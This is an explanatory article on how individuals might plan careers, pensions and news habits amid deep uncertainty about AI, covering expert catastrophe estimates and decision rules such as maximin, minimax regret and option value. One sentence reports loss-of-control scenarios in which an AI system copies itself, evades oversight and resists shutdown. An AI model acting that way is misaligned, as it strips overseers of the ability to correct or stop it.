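# How individuals should act under deep uncertainty about long-range AI outcomes

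## The choice a person faces, and why probabilities do not settle it

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will bring catastrophe, abundance or slow change, and there is no accepted method for deciding who is right. People still have to choose careers, pay into pensions, start families, support causes and decide how much AI news to read. Many of these choices take twenty or forty years to show results, and the forecasts diverge widely over that time. Planners call this deep uncertainty and have long worked with it in fields such as water supply and transport. It is a newer question how far their methods, and those of philosophers and economists, can guide one person planning one life.

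### The warnings of September 2026

The question reached a wide public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, both AI companies, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend), agreed in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", according to CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns,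 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger narrowed the claim in a follow-up post that drew less attention. According to International Business Times in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger wrote that current models pose "low" risk and that the worry is superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves.

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted by The Business Times in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the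 companies to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise the episode would look like a bid for favourable regulation. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging was marketing ahead of the companies' share listings.

A columnist at The Irish Times then asked, half in jest, why anyone should invest in a pension given such odds. The answer depends on what kind of number the 10 percent is.

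### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

Pension providers can price the chance that a customer dies before retirement because life tables record how many people of each age die in a year. The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for cases of this kind. His example was a champagne maker who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience what share will, and who treats the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike earlier ones to group and count. Building superintelligence is such a situation, because we have no record of civilisations that have done it.

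A person can still assign a probability to an uncertain event and act as if that probability were known. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, showed in 1961 that people often choose not to. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
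|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that red is likelier than black. Preferring D to C implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so black is likelier than red. The two favoured bets both have known odds. A wins one time in three and D two times in three, whereas the chance of winning B could be anywhere from zero to two in three, and that of C anywhere from one in three to certainty. Decision theorists still dispute whether people who choose this way are making a mistake, but it is well established that many people do not treat a range of possible odds as they would treat its midpoint.

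Ellsberg's urn is also a relatively easy case, because the player knows which colours are in it, knows what each draw pays, and would rather have $100 than nothing. Planners call uncertainty "deep" when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them, and all three apply to long-range AI outcomes.

### Disagreement about mechanism and about value

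Experts who fear a catastrophe describe different ways it could happen. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) divides them into people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. In the loss-of-control scenarios, a system copies itself, evades oversight and resists shutdown, or helps build successors faster than anyone can inspect them. Optimists think people would intervene in time. According to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), they expect governments and companies to repair faults as they appear, as happened with the Y2K computer bug, and argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build things in the physical world.

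The same split appears among the AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions) whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In written comments from May and June 2026, which the institute published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a large one occurred.

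Experts also disagree about how much AI will change the world if nothing goes badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an earlier round that spring, in which experts on average gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24 percent chance that it would matter about as much as agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would matter about as much as the rise of humans. That leaves about 30 percent for a smaller effect than electricity's. A thirty-year-old choosing a profession would want to plan differently for each of these outcomes.

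The third kind of disagreement is about what would count as a good result. Some experts use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A comfortable life under machines that humans cannot overrule would be doom by the last definition but might count as success by the first. People also disagree about milder outcomes. Most experts on the panel expect AI to make people better at solving problems and worse at forming meaningful relationships, and no forecast can determine how much each should matter. The dispute over slowing down is also about what to value. Amodei, in remarks included in Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026), counts the benefits humanity would forgo by not building AI as a serious loss, while David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on AI's large-scale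 risks, wants development to stop now.

### How far apart the estimates are

Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to near 100 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. In an August 2026 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the field, said 10 to 20 percent but called any such figure "a wild guess".

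Group estimates are steadier, but the groups were asked different questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Figures from either study should appear beside Hubinger's only with the date, event and time span stated.

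| Who | When | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters (median) | June–October 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2050; 2100 | 0.03%; 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts (median) | June–October 2022 | The same | 2050; 2100 | 1.1%; 3% |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
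| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts (median) | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The superforecasters' figure for 2050 differs from Hubinger's by a factor of more than 300, even though it covers a longer period and a slightly broader event. Their odds for exactly what Hubinger described should be lower still. Part of the gap is due to the age of their forecasts. The forecasters stopped revising in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their figure for 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI would reach roughly human-level ability by 2070. But a newer estimate is also lower than Hubinger's. In the 2026 panel, the median expert who assumed rapid progress by 2030 gave a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050. That is half of Hubinger's minimum, over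 a longer period, for an event that most of humanity could survive.

Averaging the estimates does not help much. The ordinary mean of 10 percent and 0.03 percent is about 5 percent, while their geometric mean, a common way to combine numbers of very different size, is about 0.5 percent. A reader cannot tell from the estimates alone which mean to use.

We also cannot yet resolve the disagreement by trusting the better forecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute) found no clear relation between accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and views on long-range risk. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute) reported that few participants changed their minds after arguing with the other camp, even though they were offered money for persuading others.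 *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that part of the disagreement comes from experts' unequal familiarity with the main safety arguments.

Estimates also depend on who is asked and how. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent when the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a near copy of one of Grace and colleagues' questions, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample. In a side experiment from the tournament, the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages and gave them different examples. Their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

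Forecasters disagree most about extreme outcomes, where no one has past cases to learn from. They come close to agreement on a nearer and smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The panel's experts put the chance of this at 62 percent and its superforecasters at 70 percent. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, therefore went somewhat too far when she told readers of The Irish Times that the predictions are scattered because people are clueless, and that we can learn little about the world from them.

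Even if somebody settled the odds of extinction, the columnist's pension question would stay open. If a contribution would be worth 100 at retirement, a 10 percent chance that nobody lives to collect it lowers its expected worth to 90, and a 0.38 percent chance lowers it to 99.6. Savers already accept a chance of dying before retirement that is often close to 10 percent. If the danger stayed at 10 percent in each of three decades, the expected worth would drop to about 73, which is a real loss but not an obvious reason to stop saving. Other futures could matter more to the saver, and their likelihood can't be inferred from the odds of extinction. A collapse in wages would make savings much more valuable, and widely shared abundance might make them nearly pointless.

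### Arranging a life and affecting the outcome

The columnist was asking how to arrange one's own life. Coxon, in resigning, was answering the question of whether and how to try to affect what happens. The two questions are easy to confuse because a change of career can serve both purposes, but the same evidence affects their answers differently.

Paying into a pension does not change the odds of any AI outcome, so a saver needs a plan that holds up tolerably across the possibilities. The 300-fold gap between estimates changes the value of a contribution by about a tenth. For someone deciding whether to spend years working to prevent a catastrophe, the same gap could multiply the expected benefit by 300, other things equal.

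People can be unsure even whether their work makes catastrophe more or less likely. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff believe they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon thinks the resulting race is itself the danger, so the two sides disagree about whether the same work reduces the risk or increases it. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone has no justified view about which of two actions has better consequences overall. People deciding how much to save seldom face this problem so sharply.

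### How closely to follow the news

Both decisions depend on information, but gathering information about AI takes time and can feed anxiety. Jenny and Justin Matthews, therapists who treat anxiety, told CBS News in *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) that more of their clients now worry about AI. They described people so preoccupied with what might happen that they are no longer present with friends and family, and they advised limiting how much AI coverage one takes in. Two clinicians' impressions are thin evidence of how common this harm is, but the harm they describe is clear.

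The September coverage also shows how little a reader may gain. The headline number was not new. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey the typical machine-learning researcher had already put the chance of extinction or something as severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question was about losing control of AI. The Irish Times column tied the 10 percent to 2030, and a summary above the Los Angeles Times article tied it to "this decade". Hubinger had given it a full ten years, so someone who read only those lines would have come away more frightened and less well informed.

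News is worth following to the extent that it could change a person's plans, but someone who has disengaged cannot tell when such news has come. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anyone abroad whose livelihood relied on those models needed to know that week.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these choices. Decision theorists have worked out rules for choosing without agreed probabilities, and moral philosophers have asked what people owe to others when long-run effects are unclear. Planners have built and revised projects under the same uncertainty. Researchers have scored past AI forecasts, surveyed the public's response to warnings, and run experiments in which people follow the news or stop following it. Other evidence comes from accounts of people who have rearranged their lives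 because of AI, or have decided not to.

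## Decision theory: rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

Decision theorists would set out the columnist's pension question as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a future (one of the broad ways AI could turn out), and each cell holds a value for how well that option does in that future. A decision rule is a procedure for picking a row. The values in the table below are invented for illustration. They run from 0 to 10 and measure how well the saver's life goes from now on, counting both what the saver gives up today and what the savings bring later.

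| Option | Slow change | Wage collapse | Shared abundance | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop saving for retirement | 3 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Save normally | 8 | 4 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Save hard | 7 | 7 | 9 | 3 |

Under slow change, AI matters about as much as the internet did, and pensions work much as they do now. In a wage collapse, machines do most paid work and people live largely on what they own. Under shared abundance, everyone is rich, so a person who stopped saving has lost nothing and has enjoyed some extra spending. In a catastrophe, the saver dies before retiring, so money did some good only if the saver had already spent it.

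A saver can reject an option without considering the odds if another option is at least as good in every future and better in some. Decision theorists call this dominance. It rules out none of the options here, because stopping is best in two of the futures, normal saving in one and hard saving in one.

### Four rules that need no probabilities

Let v(a, f) be the value of option a in future f. Four classic rules score the options as follows. Each rule selects the option with the highest score, except minimax regret, which selects the one with the lowest.

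| Rule | Score of option a | Stop | Normal | Hard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | lowest v(a, f) | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | Normal |
| Hurwicz, with α = ½ | α × highest v(a, f) + (1 − α) × lowest v(a, f) | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 | Normal |
| Equal weights | sum of v(a, f) ÷ number of futures | 4.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 | Hard |
| Minimax regret | largest gap between v(a, f) and the best value in column f | 6 | 3 | 1 | Hard |

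Under maximin, the saver compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered this reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or the chooser does not know them. (He called the rule minimax because he worked with losses instead of values.) Critics find it far too cautious because only the worst case affects the choice. Normal saving wins here because it is worth half a point more in a catastrophe, even though hard saving is worth three points more in a wage collapse. The saver would still have to choose normal saving if a wage collapse were nearly certain, as long as a catastrophe remained possible.

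Defenders reply that maximin suits choices in which falling below some minimum would be intolerable. That is a good reason to keep an emergency fund, but a weaker reason to use maximin to choose between these pension plans, because the worst outcome under both normal and hard saving is a catastrophe that no pension plan can do much about.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains its history and logic. The chooser picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best case and gives the rest to the worst case. At α = 0 the rule is the same as maximin, and at α = 1 only the best case counts. In the savings table, normal saving wins at every α below five-sixths, and stopping wins above that. Hard saving never wins, despite its good result in a wage collapse, because its best and worst cases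 are both half a point below those of normal saving.

The main complaint against the rule is that it ignores middling results, but Hurwicz had a theorem in its defence. He proved that anyone who accepts four assumptions must look only at the best and worst cases. The first is that preferences are transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). The second is that an option which does better in every future is preferable. The third is that it doesn't matter which future has which value. The fourth is that splitting one future into two makes no difference if each option has the same result in both. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* still calls the theorem's conclusion too restrictive, and anyone who agrees has to give up one of the assumptions.

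Using equal weights means giving up the last one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls the equal-weight rule the Laplace rule. A saver with no reason to think any future likelier than another gives each of the four a probability of one quarter and chooses the option with the highest average value. But the result depends on how the futures are divided. Suppose we split slow change into three futures, in which AI stalls, matters as much as the personal computer, or matters as much as the internet, and each option keeps its slow-change value in all three. The average rises to 6.83 for normal saving but only to 6.67 for hard saving, so the rule now favors normal saving instead of hard saving, although nothing about the world has changed.

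Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule has this problem, and proves it with a short example. Option A is worth 2 in one future and 1 in another, and option B is worth 1 and 2. With nothing to tell the futures apart, A and B are equally good. Splitting the second future in two makes A worth 2, 1, 1 and B worth 1, 2, 2. If splitting makes no difference, they are still equally good. A third option, C, is worth 2, 2, 1. These are B's values in a different order, so C is as good as B and therefore as good as A. Yet C is never worse than A and is better in the middle future, so it should be better than A.

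To avoid the contradiction, we must either let splitting affect the choice or give up another principle that looks just as obvious. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule violate the principle that we should prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better. Equal weights remain just as arbitrary, as Gustafsson accepts, but the proof weakens the case for replacing them with a rival rule. We could count two futures as distinct only if some possible option would turn out differently in them, but Gustafsson expects that this would enormously increase the number of futures.

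Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, the saver picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would have yielded there. Hard saving has a regret of 1 in slow change, abundance and catastrophe, and 0 in a wage collapse. The largest regret is 3 for normal saving and 6 for stopping, both in a wage collapse, so the saver chooses hard saving.

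This recommendation depends on which options are listed. Suppose a friend suggests borrowing heavily and spending it all now, worth 1, 0, 9 and 7 in the four futures. The best value in a catastrophe rises from 4 to 7, so the largest regret becomes 4 for hard saving and 3.5 for normal saving. Adding borrowing therefore switches the rule's recommendation from hard to normal saving, even though borrowing has the largest regret of any option, at 7. The other three rules still recommend the same options. One defence of the rule is that what a person gives up does depend on what was available. That is convincing if the saver would seriously consider borrowing. If not, the saver has to decide which options belong in the table before applying the rule.

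### One best guess

Bayesians hold that a person should give every future a probability, however rough, and choose the option with the highest expected value. The expected value of option a is the sum, over all futures f, of P(f) × v(a, f), where P(f) is the probability of f and v(a, f) is the value of choosing a if f occurs.

The Bayesians' theoretical case draws on Wald's own results. Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, any strategy that does not maximise expected value for some set of probabilities, or come arbitrarily close to doing so, has a rival that is never worse and sometimes better. Even a maximin choice usually maximises expected value under the least favourable probabilities, those for which the best attainable expected value is lowest. In the savings table, these are six in seven for catastrophe and one in seven for wage collapse, which give all three options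 an expected value of about 3.57. Someone who follows maximin to avoid guessing probabilities therefore makes a choice that a very pessimistic guesser might also make. Bayesians conclude that it is better to guess openly. However, the theorem does not determine the right probabilities, and that was the original difficulty.

A rough guess is often good enough. Compared with normal saving, stopping gains half a point in abundance and in catastrophe, but loses 5 points in slow change and 3 in a wage collapse. It comes out ahead only if

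0.5 × [1 − P(slow) − P(collapse)] > 5 × P(slow) + 3 × P(collapse),

which simplifies to 11 × P(slow) + 7 × P(collapse) < 1. Whenever this holds, stopping also beats hard saving. If slow change is the only alternative to abundance and catastrophe, its probability must be below one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If wage collapse is the only alternative, the limit is one in seven, or about 14 percent. So stopping has the highest expected value only for someone who thinks slow change and wage collapse together are less likely than about 9 to 14 percent, depending on the mix.

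A contributor to the forum discussion *Rational retirement plans* advised planning only for the next 20 years, because money would return almost nothing after that. On the values in the table, that advice requires near certainty that either abundance or catastrophe will arrive. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave about a 30 percent chance that AI would matter less than electricity by 2040. A young saver will retire later than that, but 30 percent is still far above the 9 percent threshold.

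The choice between normal and hard saving is more sensitive to the probabilities. If wage collapse has probability p and the other three futures share the rest equally, normal saving is worth 7 − 3p and hard saving about 6.33 + 0.67p. They are equal when p is about 18 percent, and few people could say whether their estimate was 15 percent or 20. A Bayesian can answer that the saver loses little by choosing wrongly near that point. If the right figure is 10 percent, choosing hard saving loses 0.3 points of expected value, and if it is 30 percent, choosing normal saving loses about 0.43. Stopping would lose 1.5 points in the first case and nearly 2.3 in the second.

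### A range of probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians think the honest response is to hold a range of probabilities, such as 10 to 30 percent, instead of a single number. This is called imprecise probability. One reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), is that a single number can hide the difference between known and unknown odds, which matters to many people who bet on Ellsberg's urn. The entry also uses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see what single probability anyone should give to the next object being toothpaste.

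In the savings table, let the probability of wage collapse range from 10 to 30 percent, and again divide the rest equally among the other three futures. The expected values at 10 and 30 percent are as follows:

| Option | Wage collapse at 10% | Wage collapse at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop saving | 5.2 | 4.27 |
| Save normally | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Save hard | 6.4 | 6.53 |

Normal saving is best at one end of the probability range and hard saving at the other. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Under maximality, as described in *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a person may choose any option unless one alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Under E-admissibility, a person may choose an option only if it is best under at least one of the probabilities. Both rules permit normal and hard saving but exclude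 stopping, which has a lower expected value than either throughout the range.

A stricter rule, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), picks the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest. The lowest values are 4.27, 6.1 and 6.4, so the saver must choose hard saving. Plain maximin led to normal saving instead, because catastrophe was the worst outcome. Under Γ-maximin, the least favourable probability for a normal saver is a 30 percent chance of wage collapse, which favours hard saving. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three rules for ranges exclude an option if a single alternative beats it under every probability.

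The rules can disagree about compromises. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares them on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens, a second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Γ-maximin requires the first bet, because the expected value of each of the others could be lower than 2.35. Maximality permits it, because neither of the others has a higher expected value across the whole range. E-admissibility forbids it, because at every probability at least one of the others is better. Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility. Someone who chose the third bet at random one time in five, and the second bet otherwise, could expect 2.4 whether the coin landed heads or tails, which is more than the first bet's 2.35.

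Elga objects that a person who uses ranges of probabilities can turn down free money. For example, the person might be offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet's expected value could be anywhere from −10 to 15, so declining either one seems permissible. But taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so a person who declines both gives up a certain profit. Similarly, a saver might pay a small fee to switch from normal to hard saving one year and another fee to switch back the next. Each switch is permissible, but together they leave the saver with the original plan and less money.

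Other philosophers have found rules for probability ranges that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has since accepted this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that permission to refuse both is not a serious fault, and that the rules forbidding it have odd consequences in other cases. In practice, the saver can avoid the problem by choosing one of the permitted plans and not paying to change it without a new reason.

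Choosing the ends of the range is harder. A person who avoids the choice by starting with 0 to 100 percent learns nothing from ordinary evidence, because the range stays at 0 to 100 percent after every update. The range also has to cover the uncertainties that affect the choice. If the other three futures share the remaining probability equally, stopping loses at every probability of wage collapse. But someone who cannot rule out a combined chance of abundance and catastrophe above about 86 to 91 percent has to permit stopping as well.

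### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for people who have an estimate but do not know how wrong it might be. They start by setting the lowest result they would accept. For each option they then find how far the truth could depart from the estimate, in the least favourable direction, before the result fell below that level. This distance is the option's robustness. If U(h) is the set of possibilities within distance h of the estimate, the robustness of option a for a required result r is

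the largest h for which the worst result of a within U(h) is at least r.

Suppose the saver puts the chance of wage collapse at 10 percent, divides the rest equally as before, and requires an expected value of 6.2. Normal saving meets the requirement until the chance of wage collapse reaches about 27 percent, so its robustness is about 17 percentage points. Hard saving meets it at any probability, since its expected value never falls below 6.33. If the saver requires 6.5 instead, normal saving still meets the requirement when the estimate is off by nearly 7 points, but hard saving fails even if the estimate is exactly right. Under this theory, unlike under the other rules, the choice depends on the expected value the saver requires.

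The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has called info-gap theory a "voodoo decision theory". He showed that its robustness calculation is a form of maximin, applied to a neighbourhood of the estimate. If the estimate is badly wrong, the neighbourhood may not include the truth, so a plan's success in every case inside it is weak evidence that the plan will work. Ben-Haim answers that the aim is an acceptable result rather than the best worst case. Others add that an estimate is still the best information a person has, so it is useful to know how much error a plan can tolerate.

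These replies work well for an engineer who has measured a cracked beam and wants to know how far off the measurement could be. They are less helpful for AI, where published estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of more than 300 and nobody can say which one to draw the neighbourhood around. A saver can still use the calculation to find the probability at which a plan stops being good enough, which is worth knowing even if the estimate is poor.

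### Choosing for the futures in which the choice matters

In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, offers a simpler rule, which is to plan one's private life for the futures in which private decisions make the most difference. Kaufman expected that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years and took this into account at work, but still saved for retirement, booked dance gigs a year or more ahead and raised children for something like the world of the recent past. Kaufman reasoned that most futures with extremely capable AI are either very good or very bad, and that private decisions make little difference in either. They make the most difference if AI turns out to be "not that big a deal".

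The argument's arithmetic is correct. To compare two options, a person multiplies the difference between them in each future by that future's probability, then adds the results. A future in which the options are nearly equal therefore adds almost nothing to the total, however likely it is. If someone gives slow change a 20 percent chance and divides the rest between abundance and catastrophe, normal saving still beats stopping, because it gains an expected 5 × 0.2 = 1 point from slow change and loses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points from the other two futures.

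Wage collapse fits the argument least well, because in that future AI is a very big deal and private savings matter more than they do today. Planning only for slow change leads to normal saving, which has the highest value in that column. When the table includes wage collapse, hard saving is better than normal saving if 7 × P(collapse) > 1 + P(slow). For someone who gives slow change a 30 percent chance, that means a chance of wage collapse above about 19 percent. Leaving out wage collapse does not justify stopping, but it can lead a saver to save too little.

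The same gap affects a rule of thumb in the forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* The rule is to estimate the chance that transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) will not arrive before retirement, and to save that percentage of the normal amount. A person who puts the chance at 50 percent would save half as much. The post concedes that transformative AI might come without a basic income for everyone, and suggests that people might have to save somewhat more than the rule implies to be as sure of not running out of money.

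Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Under that assumption, a 50% chance of transformative AI would not justify halving one's saving, even if savings were worthless whenever it arrived. Consider a person who earns only in the first half of life and gets no interest. If the second half is certain to need funding, this person should save half of all income. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, the person should save a third of income, which is two-thirds of the normal amount.

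Money might also matter in a good future. A commenter on *Personal AI Planning* suggested that wealth at some crucial moment could determine whether a person can afford life-extending treatment or a share of newly available resources. Suppose abundance is worth 5 to someone who stopped saving, 9.5 to a normal saver and 10 to a hard saver. Stopping then has the highest expected value only if the probability of catastrophe alone is above about 86 to 91 percent. But abundance in this case is no longer shared in the ordinary sense, and the weight the case deserves depends on how widely people expect the gains to spread.

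A likely catastrophe, by contrast, favors spending sooner. If there may be only ten years left, those years are most of what a person will have, and money spent in them does more good than in the original table. Kaufman accepts similar reasoning about medical treatment, and is somewhat more willing to live with joint problems than to undergo discomfort now for a long-term improvement. The improvement would be useless after a catastrophe, and in a good future better medicine might make the treatment unnecessary. Kaufman also sees a case for keeping money accessible while waiting for news. So private choices can matter in the extreme futures when they involve giving something up now for a distant benefit, as saving for retirement does.

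How much this changes the verdict depends on the value of stopping in a catastrophe and the probability of catastrophe. If that value rises from 4 to 7 and the other three futures share the remaining probability equally, stopping has the highest expected value once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 43 percent, compared with 83 percent in the original table. Minimax regret switches from hard saving to normal saving, and the other three rules do not change their choice. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, stopping would need a value above 30 in a catastrophe to have the highest expected value, but the scale ends at 10. At 50 percent, any value above 6 would be enough. Someone who believes the odds are that bad, and who has children at home or an urgent use for the money, has a serious case for saving less.

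## Decision theory: the value of keeping options open and of learning more

In the savings table, the saver chooses once, using only today's knowledge. But many choices that depend on AI can be delayed. A person can often wait a year before changing careers, moving house or starting a course, and may by then have a better idea of how fast AI is advancing. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A simple expected-value calculation leaves it out, and for irreversible choices this omission can be large enough to reverse the answer.

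### A secure career and a year's delay

Consider a person in a secure career who could leave it for work that pays off only if AI advances fast. On an invented scale, leaving gains 10 if AI does advance fast and loses 8 if it does not. Staying is worth 0 either way. Leaving is final, because the old employer will not take the person back. If the person puts the chance of fast advance at 40 percent, leaving now is worth

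0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8,

so the plain sum favours staying.

Suppose, though, that in a year it will be clear whether AI is advancing fast. By then the best openings will have gone to people who moved earlier, so the gain from leaving falls from 10 to 7. But the person can then leave if AI is advancing fast and stay if it isn't, which makes waiting worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.8. Leaving today is still a bad idea, but the earlier calculation left out the option of leaving later.

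Waiting can also be worth more than a move that already looks good. If the chance of fast advance is 60 percent, leaving now is worth 2.8 and waiting is worth 4.2.

| Chance of fast advance | Leave now | Wait a year but learn nothing | Wait a year for perfect news | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.8 | 0 | 2.8 | Wait |
| 60% | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | Wait |
| 80% | 6.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | Leave now |

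Let p be the chance of fast advance. Waiting a year loses 3 points if AI turns out to be fast and saves 8 points if it turns out to be slow, so the expected loss is 3p and the expected saving is 8 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 8/11, or about 73 percent, and above that it is better to leave at once. By the plain sum, leaving is better whenever p is above 44 percent, so someone who relies on it will leave too early if p is between 44 and 73 percent.

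### The result behind the example

The reasoning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) analyze decisions to build on land whose value in its natural state is uncertain. Henry's example is a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests, which a planner could fell later but could not bring back once felled.

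Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result with two periods. Let B(0) be the later benefit of keeping the land as it is and B(1) the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. A planner who preserves the land now and expects to learn the truth before choosing again can look forward to

E[max{B(0), B(1)}],

the average of the better option in each case. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages calculates

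max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]},

the better of the two averages. The first amount can never be smaller than the second. Someone who learns first can match the choice to the case, while someone who works from averages has to make one choice for every case. In the career example at 60 percent, the two amounts are 4.2 and 1.0. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, used the second calculation.

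Henry proved that planners who work from averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. So the case for waiting does not depend on caution or pessimism. Someone willing to bet on a fair coin should still wait at 60 percent, because waiting has the higher average result.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so Dixit and Pindyck count the lost option as part of the factory's cost, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the matching rule that investment should go ahead only when the cost of deferring it exceeds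 the value of the information gained by waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found in simulations that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

The same logic applies to quitting. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observes that firms are slow to invest and also stay in business through long periods of losses, and he explains both by the value of waiting. A translator or illustrator whose income AI has begun to reduce has a similar reason not to quit after one bad year, if quitting would be hard to reverse and another year would show whether the work is coming back.

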